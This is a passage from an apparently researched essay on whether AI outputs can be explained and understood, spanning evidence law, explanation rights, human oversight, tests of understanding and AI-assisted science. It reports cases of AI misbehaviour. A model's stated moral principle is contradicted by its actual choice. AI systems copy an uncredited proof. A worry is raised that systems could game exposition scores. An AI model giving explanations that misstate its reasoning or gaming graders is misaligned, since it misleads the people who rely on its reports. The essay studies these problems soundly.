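There is also a statistical reason to be wary of the presumption. Suppose that 12,000 branches balance their accounts every week, and that a bug creates a false shortfall once in every 10,000 balances. The system is right 99.99% of the time, yet it produces about 62 false shortfalls a year, or roughly 1,000 over 16 years. If real thefts are as rare as these errors, half of the shortfalls are false. The presumption is reasonable for an average output, but prosecutors bring only the unusual ones to court, and errors are far more common among those.

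### Attempts to change the presumption

Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption. The research project PROBabLE Futures (2025) proposed dividing software evidence into three tiers, one of them for complex, probabilistic AI. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti asked the House of Lords to abolish the presumption. Her amendment would let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable (Hansard, 2026). Lord Arbuthnot noted that France, Germany and India have stricter rules than Britain and that their criminal courts still function.

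Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after the government offered to change the rules of criminal procedure instead. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer was working. The committee approved for consultation a narrower draft, which its agenda describes as encouraging compliance with existing conditions. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made on 29 June, did not change the parts on hearsay or expert evidence, and the presumption remained.

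The committee has a point, since almost any modern prosecution may involve phone records, bank statements or camera footage. But Chakrabarti's version would have required proof only when someone had a reasonable challenge to make. Baroness Kidron raised a harder problem in the same debate, also in Hansard, when she asked how a person could show there had been a glitch without proper access to the system. A defendant without that access would struggle to make a reasonable challenge under either rule.

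In the United States, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert witness to use reliable methods. A party might avoid that test by presenting an AI system's output through someone who only ran the system, so the federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed a new Rule 707 that would apply the same standard to the output. The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026).

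The revised draft in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. A draft note adds that if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, a court should in most cases find that its reliability has not been established. The party offering the evidence could still establish reliability by having an expert describe how the machine was trained and by producing, for example, validation studies with a low error rate. Under the note, it also matters whether those tests took place in circumstances similar enough to the case at hand.

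The rule is not in force. *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (Williams, 2026) reports that the committee postponed it in May 2026 and that the body above the committee sent it back in June for revision and further study. The Justice Department thinks that Rule 702 already covers AI evidence and that the new rule addresses a speculative problem, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties are already presenting AI output without experts. LCJ, a group that represents corporate defendants and their lawyers, wrote *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* for a symposium scheduled for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed.

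### What the law asks people to understand

Unlike a court, a customer who has been refused credit usually can't ask for an expert, so laws on automated decisions try to give her an explanation she can follow by herself.

The leading European case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found their finances inadequate. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the EU Court of Justice held that this means explaining the procedure and principles actually used to get from the person's data to the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people couldn't follow them. The Court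 suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result.

Companies can't refuse to explain a decision just by calling the method a trade secret. If they think an explanation would reveal one, they have to give the information to a court or regulator. It then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation, which no one did for Loomis.

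American lenders have a different duty under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulation, which require them to give the specific principal reasons when they refuse credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in 2022 that an algorithm's complexity doesn't excuse a lender from this duty. One acceptable way to choose the reasons, according to the regulation's official commentary, is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose an applicant got 10 points for the length of her credit history where they averaged 30, 15 for existing debt where they averaged 22, and 20 for income where they averaged 25. Her largest shortfall is the 20 points for credit history, so the lender lists that reason first.

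This works well when a lender adds up points. A neural network doesn't assign separate points to each factor, and different ways of dividing its score among the inputs may rank the reasons differently. The commentary also allows a lender to name a factor without saying how or why it counted against the applicant. A notice that mentions only "length of credit history" is therefore less useful than the kind of answer the EU Court suggested, which might tell the applicant that two more years would have been enough.

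The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limitations, interpret their output correctly, guard against trusting it too much, and override it. Article 86 gives people seriously affected by a decision the right to a clear explanation of its main elements and of the system's role in it.

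Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, to 2 December 2027 for uses like these and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, so it appears to have kept its original date. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying those were also postponed, so people may find it difficult to use Article 86 until those rules apply.

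In the United States, some software that makes recommendations to clinicians has not counted as a medical device since 2016. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance, last revised in January 2026, recommends giving clinicians a plain-language account of the software's logic, the data behind it and how well it performed in validation. The revision relaxed the agency's approach to software that offers only one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, but kept the condition about independent review.

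Software that fails this test can still be sold, but it counts as a device, and the agency may ask for evidence that it is safe and effective.

| Rule | Who has to understand | What they have to understand |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | The person affected | How their data led to the result |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Staff who oversee the system | Its capacities, its limits and how to read its output |
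| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| US lending law | The applicant | The principal reasons for the refusal |
| US exemption for clinical software | The clinician | The basis of each recommendation |
| Draft US Rule 707 | The judge, usually with an expert's help | How the system reliably produced the evidence |

No one in the table has to understand a neural network from end to end. The draft evidence rule and the medical rules allow good test results to make up for missing explanations, but a lender can't answer a refused applicant by sending her its accuracy figures. This difference makes sense because a judge or a doctor mainly needs to know whether the output is right, and testing can help with that. The applicant also needs to know what she could dispute or change.

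### Whether explanations cost accuracy

Requiring explanations would be harder to defend if it forced institutions to use less accurate models. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019) that it usually does not, at least when the data consist of meaningful facts such as a person's age or number of convictions. Several models often predict about equally well, as Breiman noticed, and Rudin thinks at least one of them will usually be simple enough to follow.

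Her best-known example is a set of rules that a computer found by searching for the most accurate short list. It predicts that someone will be arrested within two years if any of these is true:

- He is a man aged 18 to 20.
- The person is 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences.
- The person has more than three previous offences.

On records from Broward County in Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid also found that a formula using only age and the number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time, compared with about 65% for COMPAS. Untrained people recruited online, who read a short description of each defendant, were right 62% of the time on average, and 67% when the researchers pooled their answers.

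The company behind COMPAS replied that its risk score uses six inputs, and that most of the 137 items in its questionnaire serve other purposes. This makes the result less surprising, but also makes it harder to see why the method needs to be secret. Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues found in 2020 that people did worse than algorithms when nobody told them after each case whether they had been right. That is a good reason not to replace the formula with a judge's intuition, but it doesn't count against the two-factor formula.

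A more serious objection is that predicting rearrest may be an unusually easy case for Rudin's argument. If so much of the outcome depends on chance and on where police patrol, every method may do about equally badly. The pneumonia records described earlier are a second example. Caruana and colleagues later built a model that graphs each factor's effect, so doctors can read and correct it. It was about as accurate as methods that were much harder to read, and its graph for asthma clearly showed the misleading effect.

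Readable models are harder to build for images, because a scan is a grid of pixels and no short list of rules about pixels can recognise a tumour. Rudin's group has built networks that support a label by showing similar parts of known images. These networks are nearly as accurate as ordinary ones, but nobody has shown that the method works for every kind of image. London's warning about a "lethal prejudice" is strong if the only readable model would miss cancers that a well-tested black box finds.

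Rudin also objects to the common alternative of keeping the black box and adding a second, simpler model to explain it. If the explanation agreed with the black box in every case, people could use it instead of the black box. If it agrees in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and a defendant can't tell whether his case is one of them.

A readable rule also makes it easier to object to the factors it uses, even if it is no more accurate. Anyone can see that Rudin's list counts a man's youth against him, so a defendant can object that a court should not keep him in prison longer for being 19, however well his age predicts arrest. COMPAS uses age too, but someone who sees only a score of 8 out of 10 may never think to raise the objection.

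### Whether a human reviewer helps

Many governments respond to these problems by requiring a person to check the system's output. The public policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some forbid fully automated decisions, and others require that officials be free to overrule the algorithm or that their involvement be meaningful. Green found little evidence that people can provide the oversight these policies require. People tend to defer to algorithms when they shouldn't and often overrule them in the wrong cases.

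He also argues that such policies do harm, because a nominal human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system and then blame an official for not catching its mistakes. This is the same problem as Elish's crumple zone, with a government agency in place of the car company.

Experiments mostly support Green's doubts. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments in which people and AI worked together. On average, the pairs did worse than the better of the two working alone. But when the person alone was more accurate than the AI, the pair tended to do better than either, so the result depends a good deal on what the reviewer knows.

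The best evidence in favour of human review comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Child welfare workers there use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and the fault caused some scores to be miscalculated. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues looked back at those cases in 2020 and found that workers were more likely to overrule a score when it was wrong, although they did not know about the fault. The workers had talked to the callers and could look up the families' records.

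A reviewer can't do this if she sees only the score and a button marked "approve", if she has 30 seconds for each case, or if her manager asks for a written justification only when she disagrees with the machine. Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and present evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm as intended. The agency's case would then be open to public review. This puts the burden on the people who chose the system, where Matthias's problem suggests it should be. Some agencies would also have to admit that their human check does not work.

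### Challenge and audit without an explanation

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations, even when these are difficult to provide and people can appeal and outsiders can inspect the results. She thinks people have an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. They need to know an institution's rules so that they can plan around them, and they need to know how it applied those rules so that they can object to mistakes. A worker who knows that a warehouse ranks its staff by packages scanned can decide how to work, and she can object if the ranking doesn't account for an hour when the scanners were broken.

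On this view, a right to appeal is of little use without an explanation. Rodríguez could appeal, but he couldn't show that the wrong answer on his form had mattered.

Elanor Taylor is more sceptical in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2023), arguing that the explanations people want from automated systems are hard, and perhaps impossible, to get. An applicant may learn from a list of influential inputs what the network responded to, but nothing that would justify the refusal. Taylor recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes instead, and thinks this can secure much of what people wanted from explanations.

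In a 2016 audit, the news organisation ProPublica used public records to compare the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people in Broward County with their arrests over the next two years. Among those who were not arrested again, the program had rated about 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with about 23% of white defendants. The reporters found this disparity without the secret formula, and no explanation of a single score could have revealed it.

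The company answered that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for a Black defendant as for a white one. Both sides' figures were roughly right. Mathematicians soon showed that when two groups are rearrested at different rates, an imperfect score generally can't have the same meaning for both groups and also produce false alarms at the same rate in each. The audit had therefore revealed a choice between two kinds of fairness. A court or legislature can explain and defend that choice even if nobody can explain the score.

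Outcome audits are less help when an error affects only one person. Suppose a credit agency confuses a woman with a namesake who went bankrupt, and a neural network then rejects her application for credit. If the agency makes this mistake once in 50,000 cases, an auditor looking at averages would never notice. She could get it corrected in an afternoon if the refusal letter mentioned a bankruptcy. She needs to be able to see which facts the network used, dispute any that are false, and reach someone with the authority to run the case again, but she does not need to know how the network weighs a bankruptcy.

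## How can one test whether people understand an answer?

Many rules on automated decisions assume some human understanding. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, for example, expects the people who oversee a high-risk system to be able to interpret its output. Asking staff whether they can do this is the easiest test for a hospital, but not a very informative one. People tend to overrate their understanding until they try to explain something, as Rozenblit and Keil found with zips. Low ratings can mislead too, since an expert may give herself three out of five because she knows how much she is missing.

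Ratings are an especially poor way to compare explanations, because smooth prose and a confident tone make people feel that they follow an explanation whether or not it tells them anything useful. Ratings do measure readers' confidence, which is worth recording next to a test score because someone who is confident and wrong is more likely to act on the mistake.

The alternative is to give people a task that would be difficult without understanding. Researchers have proposed several such tasks, but for only some of them have they checked whether people who do well can also do other things that understanding should make possible.

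### Predicting what a system will do

Simulatability is how well a person can predict what a system will output on new inputs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a common way to measure what an explanation adds. The person first sees an input, the system's answer and an altered input, and predicts the system's answer to the altered one. Then they get an explanation of the original answer and predict again. The measure is the difference:

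simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Suppose 40 loan officers each predict 25 decisions by a bank's neural network. They also rate how well they understand the network, on a scale from 1 to 7, before and after reading the explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 710 of 1,000 (71%) | +1 point |
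| Average self-rated understanding | 3.1 | 5.6 | +2.5 |

The explanations reduced the officers' 300 mistakes by only 10, or about 3%, though a bank that looked only at the ratings would think them a great success. They may even have corrected 60 predictions and spoiled 50 that had been right. Explanations could get high ratings and still help this little if every refusal came with a plausible reason, such as a short credit history, but no indication of how much longer the history would have to be.

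People can score well on a badly designed test without understanding the answers. If the bank approves 95% of applicants, an officer who always predicts approval will be right 95% of the time. An explanation that simply listed the network's decisions on the test cases would also let the officer predict every one correctly. Testers therefore need a balanced mix of outcomes and must keep the test cases from whoever writes the explanations.

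A question can also test something other than whether a person understood the explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) repeats an example in which a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains this by comparing their weights. To predict whether the model would also answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a person would need to know what weight it assigns to a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't mention.

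Even a well-designed test of this kind measures how well people understand the system, not the world. A doctor could learn to predict the pneumonia network's low risk scores for patients with asthma without knowing why the scores are low.

A 2020 study by Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal is still among the best on whether explanations help people predict a model's output. They tested five kinds of explanation, using models that classified film reviews and predicted people's incomes. Few of the explanations clearly helped, and people's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones did.

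In experiments published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked about 3,800 participants to guess the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model's estimates. Some participants saw a simple formula with two factors, and others saw a black box or a formula with eight factors. Those with the simple formula were best at predicting the model's estimates, but they were no better at following the model when it was right. People who could see inside a model were also worse at noticing its large errors on unusual apartments, such as one with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information had distracted them.

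Catching a system's mistakes is one of the main reasons to want people to understand it. A good simulatability score shows that someone can predict the system's output, but this doesn't make them ready to oversee it. A hospital would also have to test its staff on cases where the system is wrong.

### Do language models' explanations help?

Language models can explain their own answers in fluent prose, which makes it more important to distinguish between feeling that one understands a model and being able to predict its answers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether such explanations improve people's predictions. Their 28 participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one, first without its explanation and then with it.

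Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700 and could easily be due to chance. The result closely resembles the invented bank example. The participants' written reasons suggest why the gain in accuracy was so small. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the second question. But some people first predicted correctly, then changed their minds because of a convincing detail that was irrelevant to the model's next answer.

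GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may explain themselves better. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from families such as GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 on questions like whether a patient has heart disease. The altered question described a real case from the same dataset that differed in at most two respects. Explanations from every model improved predictions, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues also divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

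normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

On this measure, the explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the mistakes. A model's own explanation also helped slightly more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer. This is some evidence that the explanations contain information about the model and are not just plausible reasons for its answer.

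About 6% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between doing nothing, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to do nothing, and its stated reason was a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, although anyone who believed its explanation would have predicted that it would do nothing again.

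The predictors in this study were other language models, however, so the study doesn't show that people would benefit. Hong and Roth ran their test on both AI judges and people, and a judge's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, when chance alone would produce 50%. The AI judges also gained far more from the explanations than people did, about 15 points for a strong judge and 30 for a weaker one. AI predictors are cheap and let researchers test thousands of cases, but they can't replace people in a test of human understanding until the two agree much more often.

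*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a useful explanation. The model Gemma described the function call randomNum(10, 2) as returning numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns numbers from 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. An AI investigator suspected that the names of the function's two inputs, "max" and "min", caused the mistake. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts.

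Karvonen and colleagues collected thousands of such cases and used them to test three tools that read a model's internal activity. None of the tools helped an AI predictor identify which changes to a prompt would alter the model's behaviour. The tools usually described both the feature that mattered and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them. One tool's descriptions stated that link in only 0.6% of the cases where it existed. Someone who is correctly told that a model is "thinking about ranges" and "describing a function" still doesn't know whether one depends on the other.

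### "What if" questions and the test of teaching

Most people who want to understand an answer care about its subject more than the system that produced it. Kristian González Barman and colleagues, including Henk de Regt, proposed a benchmark for this in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (2024). They treat understanding as an ability to do certain things, and suggest three levels of question that people and machines could both answer. Questions about penicillin show the difference:

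- **What is the case?** Penicillin blocks enzymes that bacteria use to build their cell walls.
- **Why?** A growing bacterium with a weakened wall takes in water and bursts.
- **What if things were different?** Penicillin would do nothing to a bacterium that had no cell wall.

The last answer is true of *Mycoplasma*, which has no wall and can cause pneumonia. A student who had memorised the first two answers might not work it out, so the question tests something that testimony alone doesn't provide. But it works only once for each student, because after a teacher has told the class about *Mycoplasma*, "penicillin doesn't work on it" is another fact to memorise. The best questions are probably ones where the obvious guess is wrong, because people can't get them right from a general impression.

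It is also hard to test whether people understand a new finding, because whoever marks the test has to know the right answer. When Masters and colleagues altered the pocket that holds ATP, they had to run physics simulations to find out what should have happened. If nobody understands a finding yet, answering a good "what if" question about it may take a new experiment.

The benchmark is still a proposal. The idea that such questions reveal understanding has plenty of support in philosophy and teaching, but nobody seems to have shown that scores on the benchmark's levels predict, for example, who will notice that a result is wrong.

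Mario Krenn and colleagues suggested a different test in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022). A teacher, either a person or an AI system, explains a scientific theory to a human student. A referee then questions the teacher and the student separately in various contexts. If the referee can't tell whose explanations are better, Krenn and colleagues conclude that the teacher understands the theory.

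Krenn and colleagues designed their test to find out whether a machine understands a theory, but it may be more useful for testing the student the machine teaches. If she can answer the referee's questions without help, she understands the theory, whether or not the machine does. The referee would also have to question her before the lesson, since a bright physicist might already know the answers, and make sure she couldn't consult the machine during the test. Krenn and colleagues did not run the test, though an experiment in which chess grandmasters learned from AlphaZero comes close to the part that tests the student.

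### Seven questions about one proof

Mathematics has the most developed tests, because teachers have long known that students can copy out a proof and learn nothing from it. In 2012, Juan Pablo Mejia-Ramos and colleagues published a model for testing proof comprehension that uses seven kinds of question. Three can be answered from a few lines of the proof, and four concern the proof as a whole.

Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is short enough to illustrate all seven. Suppose a finite list contains every prime, and let *N* be the product of those primes plus 1. Some prime must divide *N*, because every whole number above 1 has a prime divisor. But no prime on the list divides *N*, because each leaves a remainder of 1. So the list was not complete.

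| Kind of question | Question about this proof | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Local: meaning of terms | Is 1 a prime? | No, a prime has to be greater than 1. |
| Local: logical status | Why does the proof start with a complete list? | It assumes the opposite of the theorem to show that this is impossible. |
| Local: justification | If 7 is on the list, why doesn't it divide *N*? | It divides the product, so it leaves 1 when it divides *N*. |
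| Whole: summary | What is the main idea? | Any finite list of primes can be used to build a number whose prime factors are not on it. |
| Whole: structure | Which step fails if we don't add 1? | *N* still has a prime factor, but that factor is now on the list. |
| Whole: transfer | Can the method show that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4? | Yes. Multiply the listed primes of this kind together and then by 4, and subtract 1. The result has a prime factor of the same kind that is not on the list. |
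| Whole: example | What happens with 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13? | *N* is 30,031, which is 59 × 509, and neither factor is on the list. |

The last question is useful because many people misremember the proof as showing that *N* is itself prime. They could get all the local questions right and still expect 30,031 to be prime. The transfer question is the hardest to answer by reciting the proof, although a student may have seen this variation in a textbook.

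Mejia-Ramos and another group of colleagues later developed multiple-choice tests for three undergraduate proofs and validated them with students. These tests have better evidence than most other tests of understanding, but the evidence covers only those proofs and that kind of student. It doesn't show that similar questions would work for specialists reading a new 700-page proof.

The method also needs somebody who understands the proof well enough to write the questions and mark the answers. On 21 November 2026, nobody could have done this for the whole Riemann proof. Questions about individual steps would have been possible, since the Lean code records which earlier results justify each step, but people could have looked up the answers there without learning why the proof works. An AI system could have written questions about the main idea, but no human could have checked its answer key.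 A comprehension test is therefore a poor way to identify the first person to understand a proof, though it is a good way to find out how far understanding has spread.

### Why clear writing is only a proxy

Asking an expert whether a proof is well written takes far less work than testing its readers. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, asks experts this when it tests AI systems on research problems with unpublished solutions. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports on a round in which 30 referees assessed 39 solutions from four systems. The referees commented on the writing, but the organisers combined their recommendations into a single verdict on each solution. A correct and comprehensible solution could not be rated below "minor revisions", however bad the exposition was.

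The verdicts are therefore a poor guide to how much a reader would learn. Two solutions to a problem in computability theory both got "minor revisions". The proof in one was sound, but a referee called its overview of the strategy "at best misleading and at worst simply a false description". The other was sometimes so pedantic that referees struggled to follow the argument. More generally, the solutions tended to cover routine steps in meticulous detail and the hardest ones only briefly.

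In the next round, about 30 referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, without knowing which system had written a solution, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026). Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and 0.5 or more counted as correct, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). The best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten problems. But correct solutions were often unclear, at least in this small sample. First Proof (2026) called the exposition "generally weak", and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had negative average scores for exposition.

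Even a separate score for exposition only records a specialist's opinion of how clear the writing is. It doesn't test whether readers can answer questions about the proof afterwards. A graduate student may get nothing from a page that the specialist finds admirably concise. The misleading overview is worse, because someone who read only that part could think they understood the proof and be wrong about how it works.

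Easier reading can also mean less learning. In a 2017 study, Somali Roy, Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock compared students who studied a proof on paper with students who studied it on a screen with animated annotations and a spoken commentary. The students with the commentary learned less, apparently because they put less effort into working out the proof themselves. This supports Tao's worry about proofs that are too polished, although teachers had designed the commentary to help.

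Tao also gives a reason to expect the proxy to get worse, which is that generative AI is unusually good at finding the gap between a measure and what it is supposed to measure. If developers train their systems to get high marks for exposition, the systems may learn to produce what referees like, such as a confident overview and neat lemmas, whether or not these help readers. An obvious check would be to give one group of readers a correct proof with a high exposition mark, give another group a correct proof of the same theorem with a low mark, and ask both groups the seven kinds of question. Nobody seems to have tried this with AI-written proofs yet.

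### Testing a community

A finding can count as understood even if most people in the field would fail a test on it, so a test of whether the field understands it can focus mainly on the people who say they can explain it.

Journal peer review rarely tests an author's understanding directly, although it covers more than a proof checker can. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) points out that an editor implicitly asks a referee five questions about a mathematics paper, and that a proof checker can settle one of them and part of another. But referees judge the manuscript and rarely question its author in person, and an author who relied on an AI system could also use it to answer their written queries.

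A live examination removes that help. The examiner can ask the author of an AI-assisted paper why a condition is necessary and follow up on a vague answer, as in the oral defence of a doctoral thesis. This makes a live examination the most direct test of whether someone can defend a result. Candidates can still rehearse likely questions, and a charming candidate may do better than a nervous one who knows more. Marks can also depend on the examiner. The US National Board of Medical Examiners dropped its bedside oral examination in the 1960s after finding that two examiners often disagreed about the same candidate. Agreeing on questions and a marking scheme in advance makes marking more consistent, but no one appears to have validated such an examination for AI-assisted research.

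Talks to other experts are a weaker version of the same test. A large audience, like the one Jack Thorne drew in Cambridge, shows only that people are interested. The questions afterwards show more about how well anyone understands the proof. For the Riemann proof, a good question would be why a longer chain of theta lifts can't prove more. Five talks by people who had no part in the proof are better evidence that understanding has spread than twenty by its authors.

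The most demanding test is whether a person can reconstruct the argument independently. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from rebuilding a formal proof and from rerunning the process that produced it. A computer could rebuild a proof of the Riemann hypothesis from its code without anyone learning anything. If a number theorist studies the argument for a month, puts it away and writes her own version without AI, she almost certainly understands it.

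A new version of a proof is much weaker evidence of understanding if we don't know how its author produced it. First Proof's second round included a geometry problem that resembled a theorem Richard Schwartz had already proved about Möbius bands. Three AI systems solved it by adapting his argument, and two of them kept his labels for the points without crediting him. A person could disguise a borrowed proof in the same way and change the labels more thoroughly. There is a similar doubt about how much of Liu's AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis reflects his own understanding.

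Researchers could also use these tests to measure what share of a field's verified findings people understand, though nobody seems to have done this for any field yet. Tao describes how the question already arises in the Erdős problems database, a website that collects problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The database contains dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many are probably correct, but in a substantial number of cases no expert has offered to vouch for them, and some of the people who submitted them say they aren't qualified to.

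A field could examine a random sample of its results. Suppose it verified 400 findings last year, and examiners choose 40 at random and look for someone who can explain and defend each one. If they find someone for 26 of the 40, the estimated share of findings that people understand is 65%, and the true share is probably between 50% and 80%. The examiners would have to decide in advance how many people need to understand a finding, and whether its authors count.

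The share of verified findings that people understand can fall even as they understand more findings. If AI doubles the number of verified findings from 400 to 800 and the number that people understand rises from 260 to 320, the share drops from 65% to 40%. A field could also raise its share without explaining anything, by no longer verifying results that look hard to explain or by splitting an easy result into ten. The share also counts a lemma that nobody will use again the same as a theorem that a hundred other papers depend on, although the theorem matters much more. It would therefore be better to publish the number of understood findings along with the share, and to examine the findings that other work depends on most.

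## Can correct answers be turned into understood ones?

An explanation can come long after the answer, as it did for aspirin. The pharmacologist John Vane didn't show until 1971 that the drug stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain and fever. Researchers want to explain answers from AI much faster, and in some cases they have done so within days.

These methods can also produce explanations that are true only of the model, not the world, so it matters which kind each method gives. For example, a correct account of why the pneumonia network gave patients with asthma low risk scores could still be no guide to how asthma affects patients.

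### Lessons from AlphaZero

A grandmaster who copies an engine's move without knowing why it is good could try to learn the idea behind it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether grandmasters could do this with AlphaZero, which learned chess only by playing against itself.

The researchers started from positions where AlphaZero's search had compared a strong line of play with a weaker one. The network represents each position as a long list of numbers. They looked for a weighted sum of a few of these numbers that stayed higher along the strong line than along the weaker one. Each sum was a candidate concept, and the positions where it was highest served as examples.

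They then dropped candidate concepts that already seemed to be present in human games. To check whether a concept could be taught, they took an early version of AlphaZero that usually chose other moves in the example positions, trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. They kept the concept only if this weaker player improved.

Four top grandmasters then tried to find the best move in a set of example positions, studied AlphaZero's moves for them, and tried again with new positions that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody explained the concepts in words. All four did better the second time, though some improved much more than others.

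This is encouraging but weak evidence. If each grandmaster had been equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would have improved one time in 16. The study also had no control group of grandmasters who practised on the same positions without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to this kind of puzzle.

The study also counted AlphaZero's move as the right answer. A grandmaster could therefore have improved by learning to predict AlphaZero's moves without understanding why they work. This matters less in chess than elsewhere, because AlphaZero's moves are usually very good and other engines can check them. A doctor who learned to predict a diagnostic network in the same way would also learn its mistakes.

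### How an antibiotic kills

In drug discovery, people can check an explanation in the laboratory. Felix Wong, James Collins and colleagues did this in *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, published in Nature at the end of 2023. They tested 39,312 compounds on the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*, trained neural networks on the results and used them to score about 12 million more. For high-scoring compounds, a search program cut pieces off the molecule to find a small part that would still score highly by itself.

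That part explains the network's score but might have had nothing to do with killing bacteria. So the researchers tested 283 compounds and found that active ones were more common among those that shared such parts. One group of related compounds also worked in mice infected with drug-resistant bacteria.

The network had helped to show which part of the molecule mattered, but the researchers needed separate experiments to learn what the compounds do. They seem to disrupt the difference in acidity across the bacterium's membrane, which the bacterium uses as a source of energy. Knowing the active part is enough to look for similar molecules, but someone who also knows the mechanism can ask whether the compounds might do the same to human cells.

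In a 2025 study, Jon Stokes and colleagues used AI to suggest how an antibiotic works. They had found enterololin, a compound that kills *E. coli* and its close relatives but spares most other gut bacteria. DiffDock, an AI model of how small molecules bind to proteins, predicted that enterololin would attach to LolCDE, a group of proteins that moves fatty molecules called lipoproteins towards the bacterium's outer membrane.

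DiffDock is much less accurate than AlphaFold 3, so its prediction was only a lead. The team grew *E. coli* that could survive the drug and found the mutations in the genes for LolCDE. They also measured which genes the drug switched on or off, and used CRISPR to reduce the amount of the suspected target. The results agreed with the prediction.

The mutations would have been good evidence even if nobody had used DiffDock, so people can accept the mechanism without trusting the model. The prediction saved time by showing the researchers where to look. They had their answer in about six months, while such work often takes up to two years. A wrong prediction would have wasted some of that time, and studies that report a success like this one don't show how often predictions are wrong.

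### Turning a network into a formula

Symbolic regression can replace a network's millions of parameters with one equation. It failed on the transformer that predicted orbits, returning a different, meaningless formula for each sample. But in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Pablo Lemos and colleagues had already recovered Newton's law of gravity this way, using about 30 years of positions for the sun, planets and larger moons.

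They succeeded largely because they built physical assumptions into the network. It had to calculate a force between each pair of bodies and use it to work out how they accelerate, and the force on one body had to be equal and opposite to the force on the other. It also had to learn the masses, which they did not supply. Symbolic regression then returned Newton's formula for the force.

The researchers had therefore assumed two of Newton's laws of motion to find his law of gravity. That is a fair way to do physics, since Newton also had laws of motion before the law of gravity. But in a field where nobody knows the right structure, researchers might assume the wrong one and still get a neat formula.

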